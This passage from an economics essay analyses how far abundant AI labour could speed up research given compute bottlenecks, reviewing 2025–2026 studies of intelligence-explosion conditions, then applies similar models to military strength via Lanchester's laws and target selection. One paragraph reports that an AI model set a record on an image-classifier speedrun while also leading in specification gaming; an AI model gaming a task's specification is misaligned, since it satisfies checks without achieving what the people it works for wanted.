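If capital's share (α) is 50%, a sixfold rise in GDP implies a σ of about 0.72. With the same σ but a capital share of 30%, hardware research could speed up by at most about 22-fold. A hundredfold speedup at that share requires a σ of about 0.79. So on a logarithmic scale, about half of the gap between sixfold and hundredfold comes from capital's smaller share, and the other half comes from assuming that thinking replaces equipment more easily in research.

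Davidson has data for the first half, since wages make up between 65% and 90% of research spending, depending on how one classifies some costs. The second half rests on the thought experiment. If σ in hardware research were 0.5, as in Jones's median field, unlimited thinking with the existing equipment would speed up that research only about 3.3-fold. Davidson's and Jones's assumptions thus imply speedups that differ thirtyfold, and neither has an estimate of how well extra thinking replaces equipment in chip research.

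The rules of the thought experiment also favour research. Suppose some of the copied minds work for a builder and find a way to put up houses with half as many cranes. That is an invention, so it counts as research, and it can't count towards the builder's output because technology is held fixed. But if a physicist finds a way to learn as much from half as many experiments, the improvement does count towards research output.

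Demand may also account for part of the limit on GDP. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that, past a certain point, people would rather have new kinds of goods than more of the same. If billions of fast minds could offer only more of today's goods, demand would limit GDP even if they had all the machines they needed. A research goal such as faster chips doesn't face this limit as long as someone wants the chips.

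The thought experiment is convincing for research that consists mostly of thinking, but less so for particle physics or drug trials. A billion brilliant physicists would still have to share the same few accelerators, and medical researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients got better.

### Doing tasks more cheaply and doing more kinds of task

In Davidson's model, better software helps research by letting AI do more kinds of task and by letting more copies of it work on each task it already does. Tadepalli (2026) separates these two effects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

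Older models of AI research measured all research effort in one unit, so enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, if this were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the new model, extra workers help only with tasks they can do.

With σ at 0.5, the amount of research is:

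R = 1 / [a²/X + (1 − a)²/L]

Here a is capability, L is the number of human researchers and X is the amount of AI labour, measured in the number of researchers who could do the same work. The formula applies as long as each AI task gets at least as much work as each human task. Otherwise, people also work on the AI's tasks, and R is L + X. The table gives results for a laboratory with 100 researchers and AI that does the work of another 100.

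| Change | Capability | AI labour | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100 | 200 |
| Efficiency rises a hundredfold | 50% | 10,000 | 396 |
| Capability rises | 95% | 100 | 200 |
| Both | 95% | 10,000 | about 8,700 |

Making AI more efficient doubles research, but further efficiency gains would add little because people still have to do half of the tasks. Making AI capable of nearly twice as many tasks, without making it more efficient, adds nothing here because the same amount of AI labour has to cover them all. Making both changes increases research more than fortyfold.

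Tadepalli uses the model to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating while the number of researchers and the stock of computing power stay fixed. The paper calls this a *software intelligence explosion*. New ideas get harder to find, so each round of progress needs more research than the last. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of cumulative research has to more than double both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling imposed by the tasks humans still do.

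The first condition depends on how fast AI efficiency and research staff grow. The baseline estimate is that AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed set of tasks, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which barely meets the condition.

The second condition depends on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks, which nobody has measured directly. Tadepalli estimates this from METR's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on how much work lies in tasks of each length, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. After subtracting the part that comes from more computing power, Tadepalli calculates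 that each doubling of research raises the human ceiling about elevenfold, far more than the condition requires.

Both estimates are very uncertain. In simulations that vary the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of cases, and the efficiency condition is the harder one to meet in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and it includes the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency.

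The capability estimate looks too high to me as a description of research as a whole.

If the time horizon kept doubling every 131 days and all of its growth counted, the work left to people would shrink by about 92% a year. This calculation assumes that a model can do every task below a certain length, but METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result. A researcher may need only an afternoon to see that a promising project is a dead end, but an AI that can write software for days may still miss it.

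### What research agents still fail at

By 2026, AI could do most of the engineering in AI research. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of SWE-Bench, a test of real software problems. He also says that most people he meets at leading AI companies use AI to write all their code. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes an AI that did a whole stage of another model's training from a fairly vague instruction.

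AI also does well on research problems with a clear score. The score makes a problem easier for AI, but AI can also exploit it. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested whether AI models could shorten the time needed to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip. Claude Fable 5 set a new record, and it also led in specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a task while missing its purpose.

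AI agents did much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the papers graded both results and rejected them.

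These were only two research problems, and the authors graded the agents after settling on their own answers, which may have made them strict. Still, the agents failed at the research questions, not the engineering, which fits a process where the tasks left to humans are the bottleneck.

Companies' reports about their own staff are harder to interpret. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers more than doubled their output of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with GPT-5.6. That measures how much they use AI, and doubling AI use may produce much less than double the progress. Speeding up engineering alone also has a limited effect. If engineering makes up half of the work and σ is 0.5, research would at most quadruple even if engineering took no time, and only if the engineers could do the remaining work equally well.

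The Decoder reports that Anthropic put the share of directional decisions that people still make in its research at a single-digit percentage. That count doesn't show how much the decisions matter. Choosing which kind of model to build and choosing the next setting to try each count as one decision, but a mistake in the first can waste a year. The count therefore can't justify giving those decisions a weight of 5%, at which research with σ at 0.5 could run up to 400 times as fast if AI did everything else without limit.

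Weighting tasks by staff time has a different drawback. Tadepalli mentions a catalogue in which Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time staff spend on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Once AI takes over a task completely, staff spend no time on it, so its weight falls to zero. A company could automate more tasks every year while the measured share of automated work hardly changed. Fixed weights from an earlier year, like the 2020 wages in Davidson's model, avoid this problem.

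### Mathematics

Jones gives pure mathematics as an example of a field that consists almost entirely of thinking. A mathematician needs no laboratory or patients, and others can check a finished proof step by step, increasingly with a computer's help. In the formula of Aghion and colleagues, with σ at 0.5 and unlimited AI labour, progress is 100 times as fast if AI does 90% of the work and 10,000 times as fast if it does 99%.

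The share of the work that AI can do depends on the goal. Finding proofs is most of the work of settling problems that mathematicians have already stated. Understanding mathematics better also requires someone to find new questions and develop ideas that others can use, and people need time to read and absorb the proofs. As proofs become easier to produce, these other tasks may come to limit progress.

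Even on a fixed list of open problems, progress may slow because the remaining problems may be harder. In that case φ is negative, and the same amount of work solves fewer problems each year even if AI remains just as good at finding proofs.

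## Research progress and the computing power that experiments need

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works, whereas a mathematician can check a proof by reading it. Training takes chips, and better software can't make more of them. Cognitive labour in AI research could therefore become extremely cheap while *experimental compute*, the computing power that runs research experiments, stays scarce.

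AI could increase the supply of research labour far more than the supply of computing power for experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, while AI models use roughly half a million on a research task of up to eight hours. If AI matched expert researchers while using as much computing power as today's models, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. How much that would speed up progress depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and experimental compute.

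### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the purchases of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy far more compute per employee. Their equation is:

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

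K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Each company has its own constant, which accounts for lasting differences between companies.

The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and much of it is guesswork. The headcounts include all staff, not only researchers. Some wages come from company accounts and the rest from job adverts and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company probably used. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of the estimated compute used to train each company's models. That ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year.

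This version gives a σ of 2.58, which means compute and labour are strong substitutes. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company uses six times as much compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. The number of such near-frontier experiments is x·K/T, where T is the compute that goes into training the models themselves. The factor x describes how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. The equation gains one term:

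ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + (1 − σ)·ln T + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions. The table shows both versions, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
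|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Price of compute calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Only wage differences that follow local pay levels | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The standard errors account for guesswork in the data, except in the last row. For the full data, the 95% range is about 1.3 to 3.9 with raw compute. With near-frontier experiments, the upper end of the range is about 0.7.

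Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate of σ falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. That value makes compute and labour weak complements, though it is within one standard error of 1. The finding that they are substitutes therefore depends on how one measures prices, even before considering near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but this is true only of the near-frontier version.

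### Why one assumption reverses the answer

Suppose chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company with a constant staff responds by using a hundred times as much compute, both for research and for training its main models. Measured in raw compute, σ is 2, because compute per employee rose by a factor of 10² when its relative price fell by a factor of 10.

But an experiment near the size of the main models now takes a hundred times as much compute. Each unit of compute costs a tenth of what it did, so the experiment costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per employee despite the higher price, so σ is 0 when measured in near-frontier experiments.

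Both calculations describe the same chip purchases but rest on different assumptions about whether researchers need computation of any kind or tests at close to full scale.

The data can't settle this, because Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They warn that this assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed the same over the years, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

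Whitfill and Wu do see a sign that the raw-compute version is wrong. They argue that if it were right, adding training compute to the equation should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes completely. This is weak evidence, because they calculated research compute from training compute, so the same numbers appear on both sides of the equation. Adding training compute could therefore change the estimate whichever version is correct.

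### A hundredfold increase in cognitive labour

Suppose cognitive labour in AI research rises a hundredfold while experimental compute stays fixed. In a CES function where both inputs start at 1, each input's weight equals its initial share of spending, provided the company divides its budget to get the most output. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's share at 59% to 75%, so the table uses two thirds. The output elasticity of labour therefore starts at one third.

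| σ | Where the value comes from | Research effort multiplied by | Output elasticity of labour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near-frontier version | 1 | 0% |
| 0.72 | Upper end of that version's 95% range | 2.3 | 8% |
| 0.89 | Raw compute, different price calculation | 3.6 | 22% |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas function | 4.6 | 33% |
| 2.58 | Raw compute | 20 | 89% |

Progress would speed up by at most these factors, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Additional cognitive labour stops mattering only if σ is near 0. At σ = 0.89, which still counts as complementary, another 1% of labour adds 0.22% to research effort.

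The differences grow if better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the yearly improvement in algorithms is θ·A^φ·F^λ. Here A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort from the CES function, θ is a constant, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate work. The exponent φ measures the effect of past progress on new ideas, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. Once AI can replace researchers, labour grows in step with A, and progress becomes explosive if:

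- φ + λ > 1, when σ is above 1
- φ + (1 − a)·λ > 1, when σ is 1 and a is compute's weight
- φ > 1, when σ is below 1

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible, because human researchers alone could have caused an explosion if it held. Even a σ of 1 may be too low for an explosion. Chan and colleagues quote Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns to AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. Returns above 1 mean that progress accelerates, but these estimates leave out the compute bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if σ is 1 and compute's weight is two thirds, the returns fall to a third of their value, which puts them all below 1.

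### Getting more out of the same chips

A common reply to the bottleneck argument is that better thinking increases the effective supply of compute, much as better predictions make each drug trial more useful. This doesn't require a different value of σ, and it would speed up research even if σ were exactly 0.

*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computing time AI agents waste. Agents were given research questions and a few simulated chips, which replay recorded training runs at their original speed. One task was to decide which of nine optimizers (methods for adjusting a model during training) to adopt. It was clear within half an hour that eight of the nine would fail, so a careful engineer would have stopped those runs early and needed 4.0 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all fifty training runs to the end and took 19.0 hours to reach the right answer.

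At market prices, the model's tokens cost about $2 and the chip time about $520. Thinking made up 0.4% of the total cost, but better thinking would have saved almost four fifths of the chip cost. The chips were busy 93% of the time, so a manager who checked only for idle hardware would have missed this waste.

Across eight models, the agents spent 52% of their chip time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unnecessary work, and left the chips idle for the other 26%. A program that made agents plan first and then managed the jobs for them removed over 80% of the extra time. These figures probably overstate the waste in ordinary research, because Pakhomov and colleagues kept only tasks on which agents persistently lost time. If 52% of chip time is useful, removing all the waste would let the same chips do only 1.9 times as much useful work.

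More planning can also reduce the number of experiments. An agent in *PrimeScientist* (2026) used 38% of its tokens for planning. It made 112 research attempts across six tasks, compared with 158 for the alternative, and its results were comparable or better.

Choosing a better question can save more computing power than running a fixed set of experiments efficiently. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* with eight open-ended AI research problems. AI models and human experts designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. Claude Opus 5.5 got as much out of an hour of chip time as the best human attempts did out of 2.3 hours (95% range 1.15 to 4.37).

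Jaffe and Sherburn treat this as a multiplier on experimental compute. If it carried over to a whole company and σ were near 0, research would go 2.3 times as fast, as though the company had 2.3 times as many chips. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, so models are mainly getting faster at reaching results that experts could also reach.

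The test also favours AI in some ways, because its problems have clear scores and quick feedback, and all the experiments fit on one chip. Each attempt ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2.3 means the work finishes sooner on the same chip. It may not mean that the work needs fewer chips.

### Smaller experiments and more efficient code

If researchers could learn from much smaller experiments, they could run many more of them. Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version represents this as a higher x. A tenfold rise in x has the same effect as ten times the experimental compute and doesn't change σ, so this too is an argument about effective supply.

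Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) goes further and questions whether near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck. Over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did.

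That is a good argument against a strict limit, but measured progress in algorithms may owe something to the growth in compute. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves performance much more in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test.

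So researchers relying on small experiments would probably miss some of the most valuable ideas. How many they would miss is unclear, partly because researchers at growing companies have had good reason to look for methods that suit large models. Better theories of how results change with scale could reduce that number.

More efficient algorithms also let a company do more with the same computing power. Forethought notes that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability and twice as many AI researchers. Since both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the condition for explosive progress then becomes φ + λ > 1, even when σ is below 1.

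Chan and colleagues counter that more efficient algorithms also make the company's main training runs more powerful, so an experiment near the new frontier takes as large a fraction of the chips as before. Efficiency therefore helps only if researchers can learn from models at a fixed level of ability. A company could work that way for a while, but it might fall behind rivals that use the computing power they save to train stronger models.

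### Reasons to expect a higher σ

Forethought also disputes the value of σ. Economists' estimates of σ for other kinds of production, converted from ρ, run from about 0.45 to 0.87. In a CES function with equal weights, unlimited cognitive labour could speed up AI research by at most about 2 times at the low end of that range and 100 times at the high end. Forethought finds a ceiling below 10 times implausible and expects σ to lie between 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 times or higher.

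That ceiling is very sensitive to compute's weight, which Forethought sets at a half and treats as less important. With a weight of two thirds and σ at 0.83, the ceiling falls from 32 to about 7.6. At that weight, the ceiling can be above 10 only if σ is at least 0.85.

The most direct argument for a higher σ is that companies can reorganise. Perhaps for that reason, long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones. Fast AI researchers might find new methods within weeks. They could, for example, work on *scaffolding*, the software that gives a finished model tools and instructions, because improving it takes few large experiments. Different methods may have different values of σ, so Forethought expects companies to choose whichever makes the best use of abundant labour.

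Economists have also estimated σ from modest changes in the ratio of labour to capital, often about a doubling. This is a reason to distrust every row of the table above, including the rows that favour labour.

Forethought's belief in a high ceiling rests largely on ways to save compute, such as running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping failed runs early. A forecaster should count these either as a higher σ or as extra effective compute, but not both. The choice affects how much new chips would speed up research. For example, a hundredfold rise in labour could speed up research sevenfold in either case. If σ is near 0 and better thinking has made each chip seven times as productive, doubling the number of chips would then double the pace of research. If σ is 0.89 with equal weights, doubling them would raise the pace by only about 54%.

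Forethought also mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. This suggests that better researchers get more out of the same experiments. It is weak evidence about σ, which describes what happens when a company adds more labour of the same kind, and the companies in Whitfill and Wu's data could not buy a large increase in researcher quality at any price. Other researchers whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute to hold progress back but still guessed that abundant AI labour would make it 2 to 20 times as fast.

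Chan and colleagues add that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. That shows labour matters now, but σ could still be 0. If it is, a company that already has labour and experiments in the right proportions would lose a lot from having fewer researchers and gain nothing from having more.

### The evidence in September 2026

The dispute was still unresolved in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on σ "inconclusive". Chan and colleagues find "mixed evidence" on whether limited compute would stop an explosion, and say it is unclear whether experiments must grow along with the largest models.

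Cunningham and colleagues also tried to avoid the question of σ by measuring how much research speeds up overall as AI improves. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They roughly calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or staff if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point models gained recently raised productivity by about 9%. The estimate uses a report by Anthropic's engineers that AI made them four times as productive, and the 16 points the company's models gained between February 2025, when coding agents arrived, and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also describes only the engineers' own work, so if experiments are the bottleneck, research as a whole sped up less. But the researchers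 expect the gain per point to keep rising as AI takes over more of the work, so 9% may already be out of date.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That compute could have run experiments instead. If OpenAI divides its compute sensibly, extra cognitive labour was still worth about as much to it as extra experiments, which would not be true if labour were already abundant and σ were near 0. But the share may have started out tiny, so this doesn't show what another hundredfold increase would do.

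### A trial that would measure σ

Cunningham and colleagues describe a direct test in which an AI company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. The simplest design has four groups of teams. One group works as usual, one gets twice the labour, one gets twice the compute, and one gets twice as much of both.

Let A be the factor by which progress rises with twice the labour, B the factor with twice the compute, and C the factor with both. In a CES function, σ is below 1 if A × B is less than C, and above 1 if A × B is greater. When C is 2, ρ is the nonzero solution of:

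A^ρ + B^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ

and σ is 1/(1 − ρ), as before. If A is 1.2 and B is 1.3, σ is about 0.3. If they are 1.3 and 1.4, σ is about 0.56, and if they are 1.4 and 1.5, it is about 1.7. A difference of 0.1 in each answer can thus separate a hard bottleneck from none, and research progress is difficult to measure that precisely.

Such a trial would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper alternatives. A company could survey its managers about how much more progress they would make in each of the three cases, but their guesses would have to be very accurate to estimate σ precisely. The other option is to use AI labour instead of human labour. This would also let researchers increase labour a hundredfold, a scale at which different values of σ lead to very different results. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, already lets experimenters vary the budget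 for generating data, training models and evaluating them. To complete the design, they would also need to vary the amount of agent labour.

Nobody seems to have run such a trial. In 2025 Whitfill and Wu announced plans for randomised trials, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed the experiment among the data they wanted.

A trial on small models would also not show whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones, which Ho and Whitfill propose testing separately. A full test takes as much compute as training a leading model, and only a few companies have that much.

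## Military output

The evidence on military production comes from simple models, old battles and wartime records, because no army can fight the same war twice with different amounts of scouting and ammunition. An AI company, by contrast, could run a trial, given enough money, to measure how far extra staff make up for scarce chips.

A defence ministry, rather than consumers, sets the mix of scouting and shells, usually before anyone knows what the next war will require. Military output is also relative. An army that doubles its strength gains no advantage if its enemy does the same, whereas a new drug cures patients whatever other companies do. Enemies also adapt, while a protein doesn't change shape in response to better docking methods. An army that comes under better surveillance will hide, scatter, put out decoys and jam radios.

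### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of combat with aimed guns. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. A blue force of B units and a red force of R units shoot at each other. Each blue unit puts b red units out of action per day, and each red unit puts r blue units out of action:

dR/dt = −b·B and dB/dt = −r·R

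Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives:

b·B² − r·R² = constant

The difference keeps its sign throughout the battle, so if both sides fight to the end, the winner is the side with the larger value of effectiveness times the square of its numbers. This value is called the side's *fighting strength*.

A force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and also lasts longer under fire. In MacKay's example, the red force has twice as many units as the green, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red's strength is 4 (2² × 1) and green's is 3 (1² × 3), so red wins. If green can fight the two halves of the red force one after the other, each half has a strength of 1, and green wins with nearly 60% of its units left.

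The output elasticity of strength is 1 for effectiveness and 2 for numbers, however good the force already is. A force that becomes a hundred times as effective becomes a hundred times as strong, and a further 1% gain in effectiveness still adds 1% to its strength. Effectiveness therefore doesn't lose importance as it improves, unlike screening in the laboratory with fixed teams.

The elasticities of 1 for effectiveness and 2 for numbers depend on the scale used to measure fighting strength, as with chess ratings. Taking the square root of fighting strength would give the same winner in every battle, but the elasticities would be ½ and 1. On any scale, 1% more units are worth as much as 2% more effectiveness, so a hundredfold rise in effectiveness only just makes up for being outnumbered ten to one.

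The square law assumes that every unit can see and reach the enemy and moves to a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last one. It also assumes that effectiveness stays constant and that nobody retreats or receives reinforcements. Gunners who don't know where their enemies are can only fire into an area. Their shots are more likely to hit when more enemies are in the area, which cancels one of the two advantages of numbers. Strength is then proportional to numbers instead of their square (the *linear law*), and according to MacKay, strength also falls as the enemy spreads out. Finding targets can therefore change the production function itself, by moving an army from the linear law to the square law.

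Lanchester's model takes effectiveness as given. But the rate at which a unit destroys enemies depends on several tasks, such as finding a target, deciding to attack it and hitting it, and these tasks may be strong complements. If an army finds targets a hundred times faster but runs out of shells, its effectiveness rises by less than a factor of a hundred.

### What real battles show

The best evidence for the square law comes from Iwo Jima, which American forces took from Japan in 1945 after 36 days of fighting. In 1954, J. H. Engel fitted the law to the daily number of American troops in the battle. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated the work with modern methods and found that the law explained 99.4% of the variation in those numbers. In Engel's fit, each Japanese soldier put about five times as many opponents out of action per day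 as each American did. But the Americans sent in about 3.4 times as many troops, which under the square law is enough to outweigh a disadvantage in individual effectiveness of up to 11 to 1.

This support is weaker than it appears. The linear law explained 90% of the variation, and a third version, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers, explained 94%. Many curves fit a series that mostly declines from day to day. The daily Japanese numbers came from the model, not from records. Stymfal also calculated the effectiveness of Japanese troops separately for each day. It varied widely and tended to fall, although the law requires it to be constant.

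Other battles fit the laws less well. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) tested the laws on two of the largest battles of the Second World War and found that none fitted particularly well or consistently better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) reports that neither the linear nor the square law fits data from the whole campaign. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that loss rates at Kursk changed over time, perhaps because the armies changed their tactics and use of the terrain.

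Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, studied a campaign in the Korean War. The data did not fit a single square-law battle, but they fit both three such battles in a row and three periods with constant casualties. Hartley and Helmbold concluded that the law was neither proven nor disproved. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on data the institute had compiled, none of which could establish the square law. For aircraft, *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* rejects the law outright. It finds that attackers and defenders face different rules, so outnumbered defenders may do better to disperse than to mass.

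Troop numbers alone are also a poor guide to who wins. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) describes a study by Willard in which the ratio of forces predicted success poorly in both sets of battles examined. MacKay cites Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which implies that strength is proportional to effectiveness times numbers to the power 0.7. With that exponent, a hundredfold rise in effectiveness would make up for being outnumbered about 700 to one, compared with ten to one under the square law. Neither figure is reliable enough for planning a war, and the gap between them shows that these data are little help in deciding how many soldiers to trade for better technology.

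The tests mostly estimate the exponent on force size. They don't show whether better technology keeps making an army stronger at a steady rate, because they estimate effectiveness from losses. Saying that an army's strength rises in proportion to its effectiveness (an elasticity of 1) is close to a definition, so the empirical question is how much any one task contributes to effectiveness.

### From strength to the chance of winning

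In Lanchester's model the stronger side always wins, but real wars also depend on luck. Economists allow for this with a *contest success function*, which turns the strengths of the two sides into a chance of winning. A simple version is:

p = m₁ / (m₁ + m₂)

Here p is the first side's chance of winning, and m₁ and m₂ are the two sides' strengths. If the first side becomes 1% stronger, its chance of winning rises by p × (1 − p) percentage points.

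| Strength relative to the opponent | Chance of winning | Gain from 1% more strength | Chance after doubling strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% | 0.08 points | 17% |
| Equal | 50% | 0.25 points | 67% |
| Ten times | 91% | 0.08 points | 95% |
| A hundred times | 99% | 0.01 points | 99.5% |

A state that is already ten times as strong as its rival can add to its strength as easily as before, but has much less use for more. This satiation is a demand effect, even though there are no consumers, because it comes from the state's goal rather than its ability to produce strength. A state that wanted military strength for its own sake would keep building.

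How soon satiation sets in depends on what the state wants. Its odds of winning, p/(1 − p), rise by 1% with every 1% of extra strength, however strong it already is. A government that could not survive a single defeat would care a great deal about going from ten times its rival's strength to a hundred times, because its chance of losing would fall from 9% to 1%. Extra strength can also save lives even when victory is already certain. Under the square law, if units are equally effective, a force with twice the enemy's numbers loses about 27 units for every 100 it destroys, and one with ten times the numbers loses about 5.

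Extra military strength keeps its value when a rival's strength grows equally fast. If AI makes two evenly matched sides a hundred times as strong, each still has a 50% chance of winning, and another 1% of strength still raises that chance by 0.25 percentage points. AI would leave the balance of power unchanged, but if one side gave it up, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 1%.

Rivalry also affects spending. Suppose victory is worth V to each side, a unit of strength costs the first side c₁ and the second side c₂, and each side buys the amount that is best for it given what the other buys. Each side then spends:

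V × c₁·c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)²

If strength costs both sides the same, each spends a quarter of V, however low the cost is. So if strength becomes ten times cheaper for both, each buys ten times as much. If it becomes ten times cheaper for only one side, both cut their spending to about 8% of V, the leader because it is comfortably ahead and the other because catching up is too expensive. The leader then has a 91% chance of winning. Someone who judged the technology by military budgets might conclude that it had stopped mattering because spending had fallen by two thirds, even though it had given one side a decisive lead.

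### Finding targets faster with the same munitions

Suppose an army can find 10 enemy targets a day and fire 50 missiles a day, each of which destroys one target. Finding targets is the bottleneck, so if the army finds 1% more targets, it destroys 1% more.

AI now makes the search a hundred times faster, so the army finds 1,000 targets a day instead of 10, but it still has only 50 missiles a day. It therefore destroys 50 targets a day, five times as many as before. A fivefold improvement in the search would have been enough to achieve this, so the remaining twentyfold improvement adds nothing. This is a pure supply effect, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of zero.

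The result changes if some targets are worth more than others, since an army with 1,000 targets to choose from can save its missiles for command posts and radars and ignore the trucks. Suppose the values of targets follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which means many minor targets and a few very valuable ones. If the army finds F targets, has M missiles and always picks the best targets, then as long as F is at least M, it destroys a total value of about:

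M × [1 + ln(F/M)]

| Targets found per day | Missiles fired | Value destroyed if all targets are alike | Value destroyed if the army picks the best | Output elasticity of finding targets when the army picks the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 | 315 | 16% |

With a choice of targets, the hundredfold improvement raises damage twentyfold instead of fivefold, because each missile now does four times as much damage. Finding targets still has an elasticity of 25%, but missiles have become the scarcer input. Doubling the number of missiles would raise damage by 65%, while doubling search speed again would raise it by only 17%.

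If each side's strength is proportional to the damage it can do, an army that started level with its opponent would have an 83% chance of winning after the fivefold rise and a 95% chance after the twentyfold rise. The difference depends entirely on ranking the targets correctly, because an army that picked 50 of its 1,000 targets at random would get only the fivefold rise.

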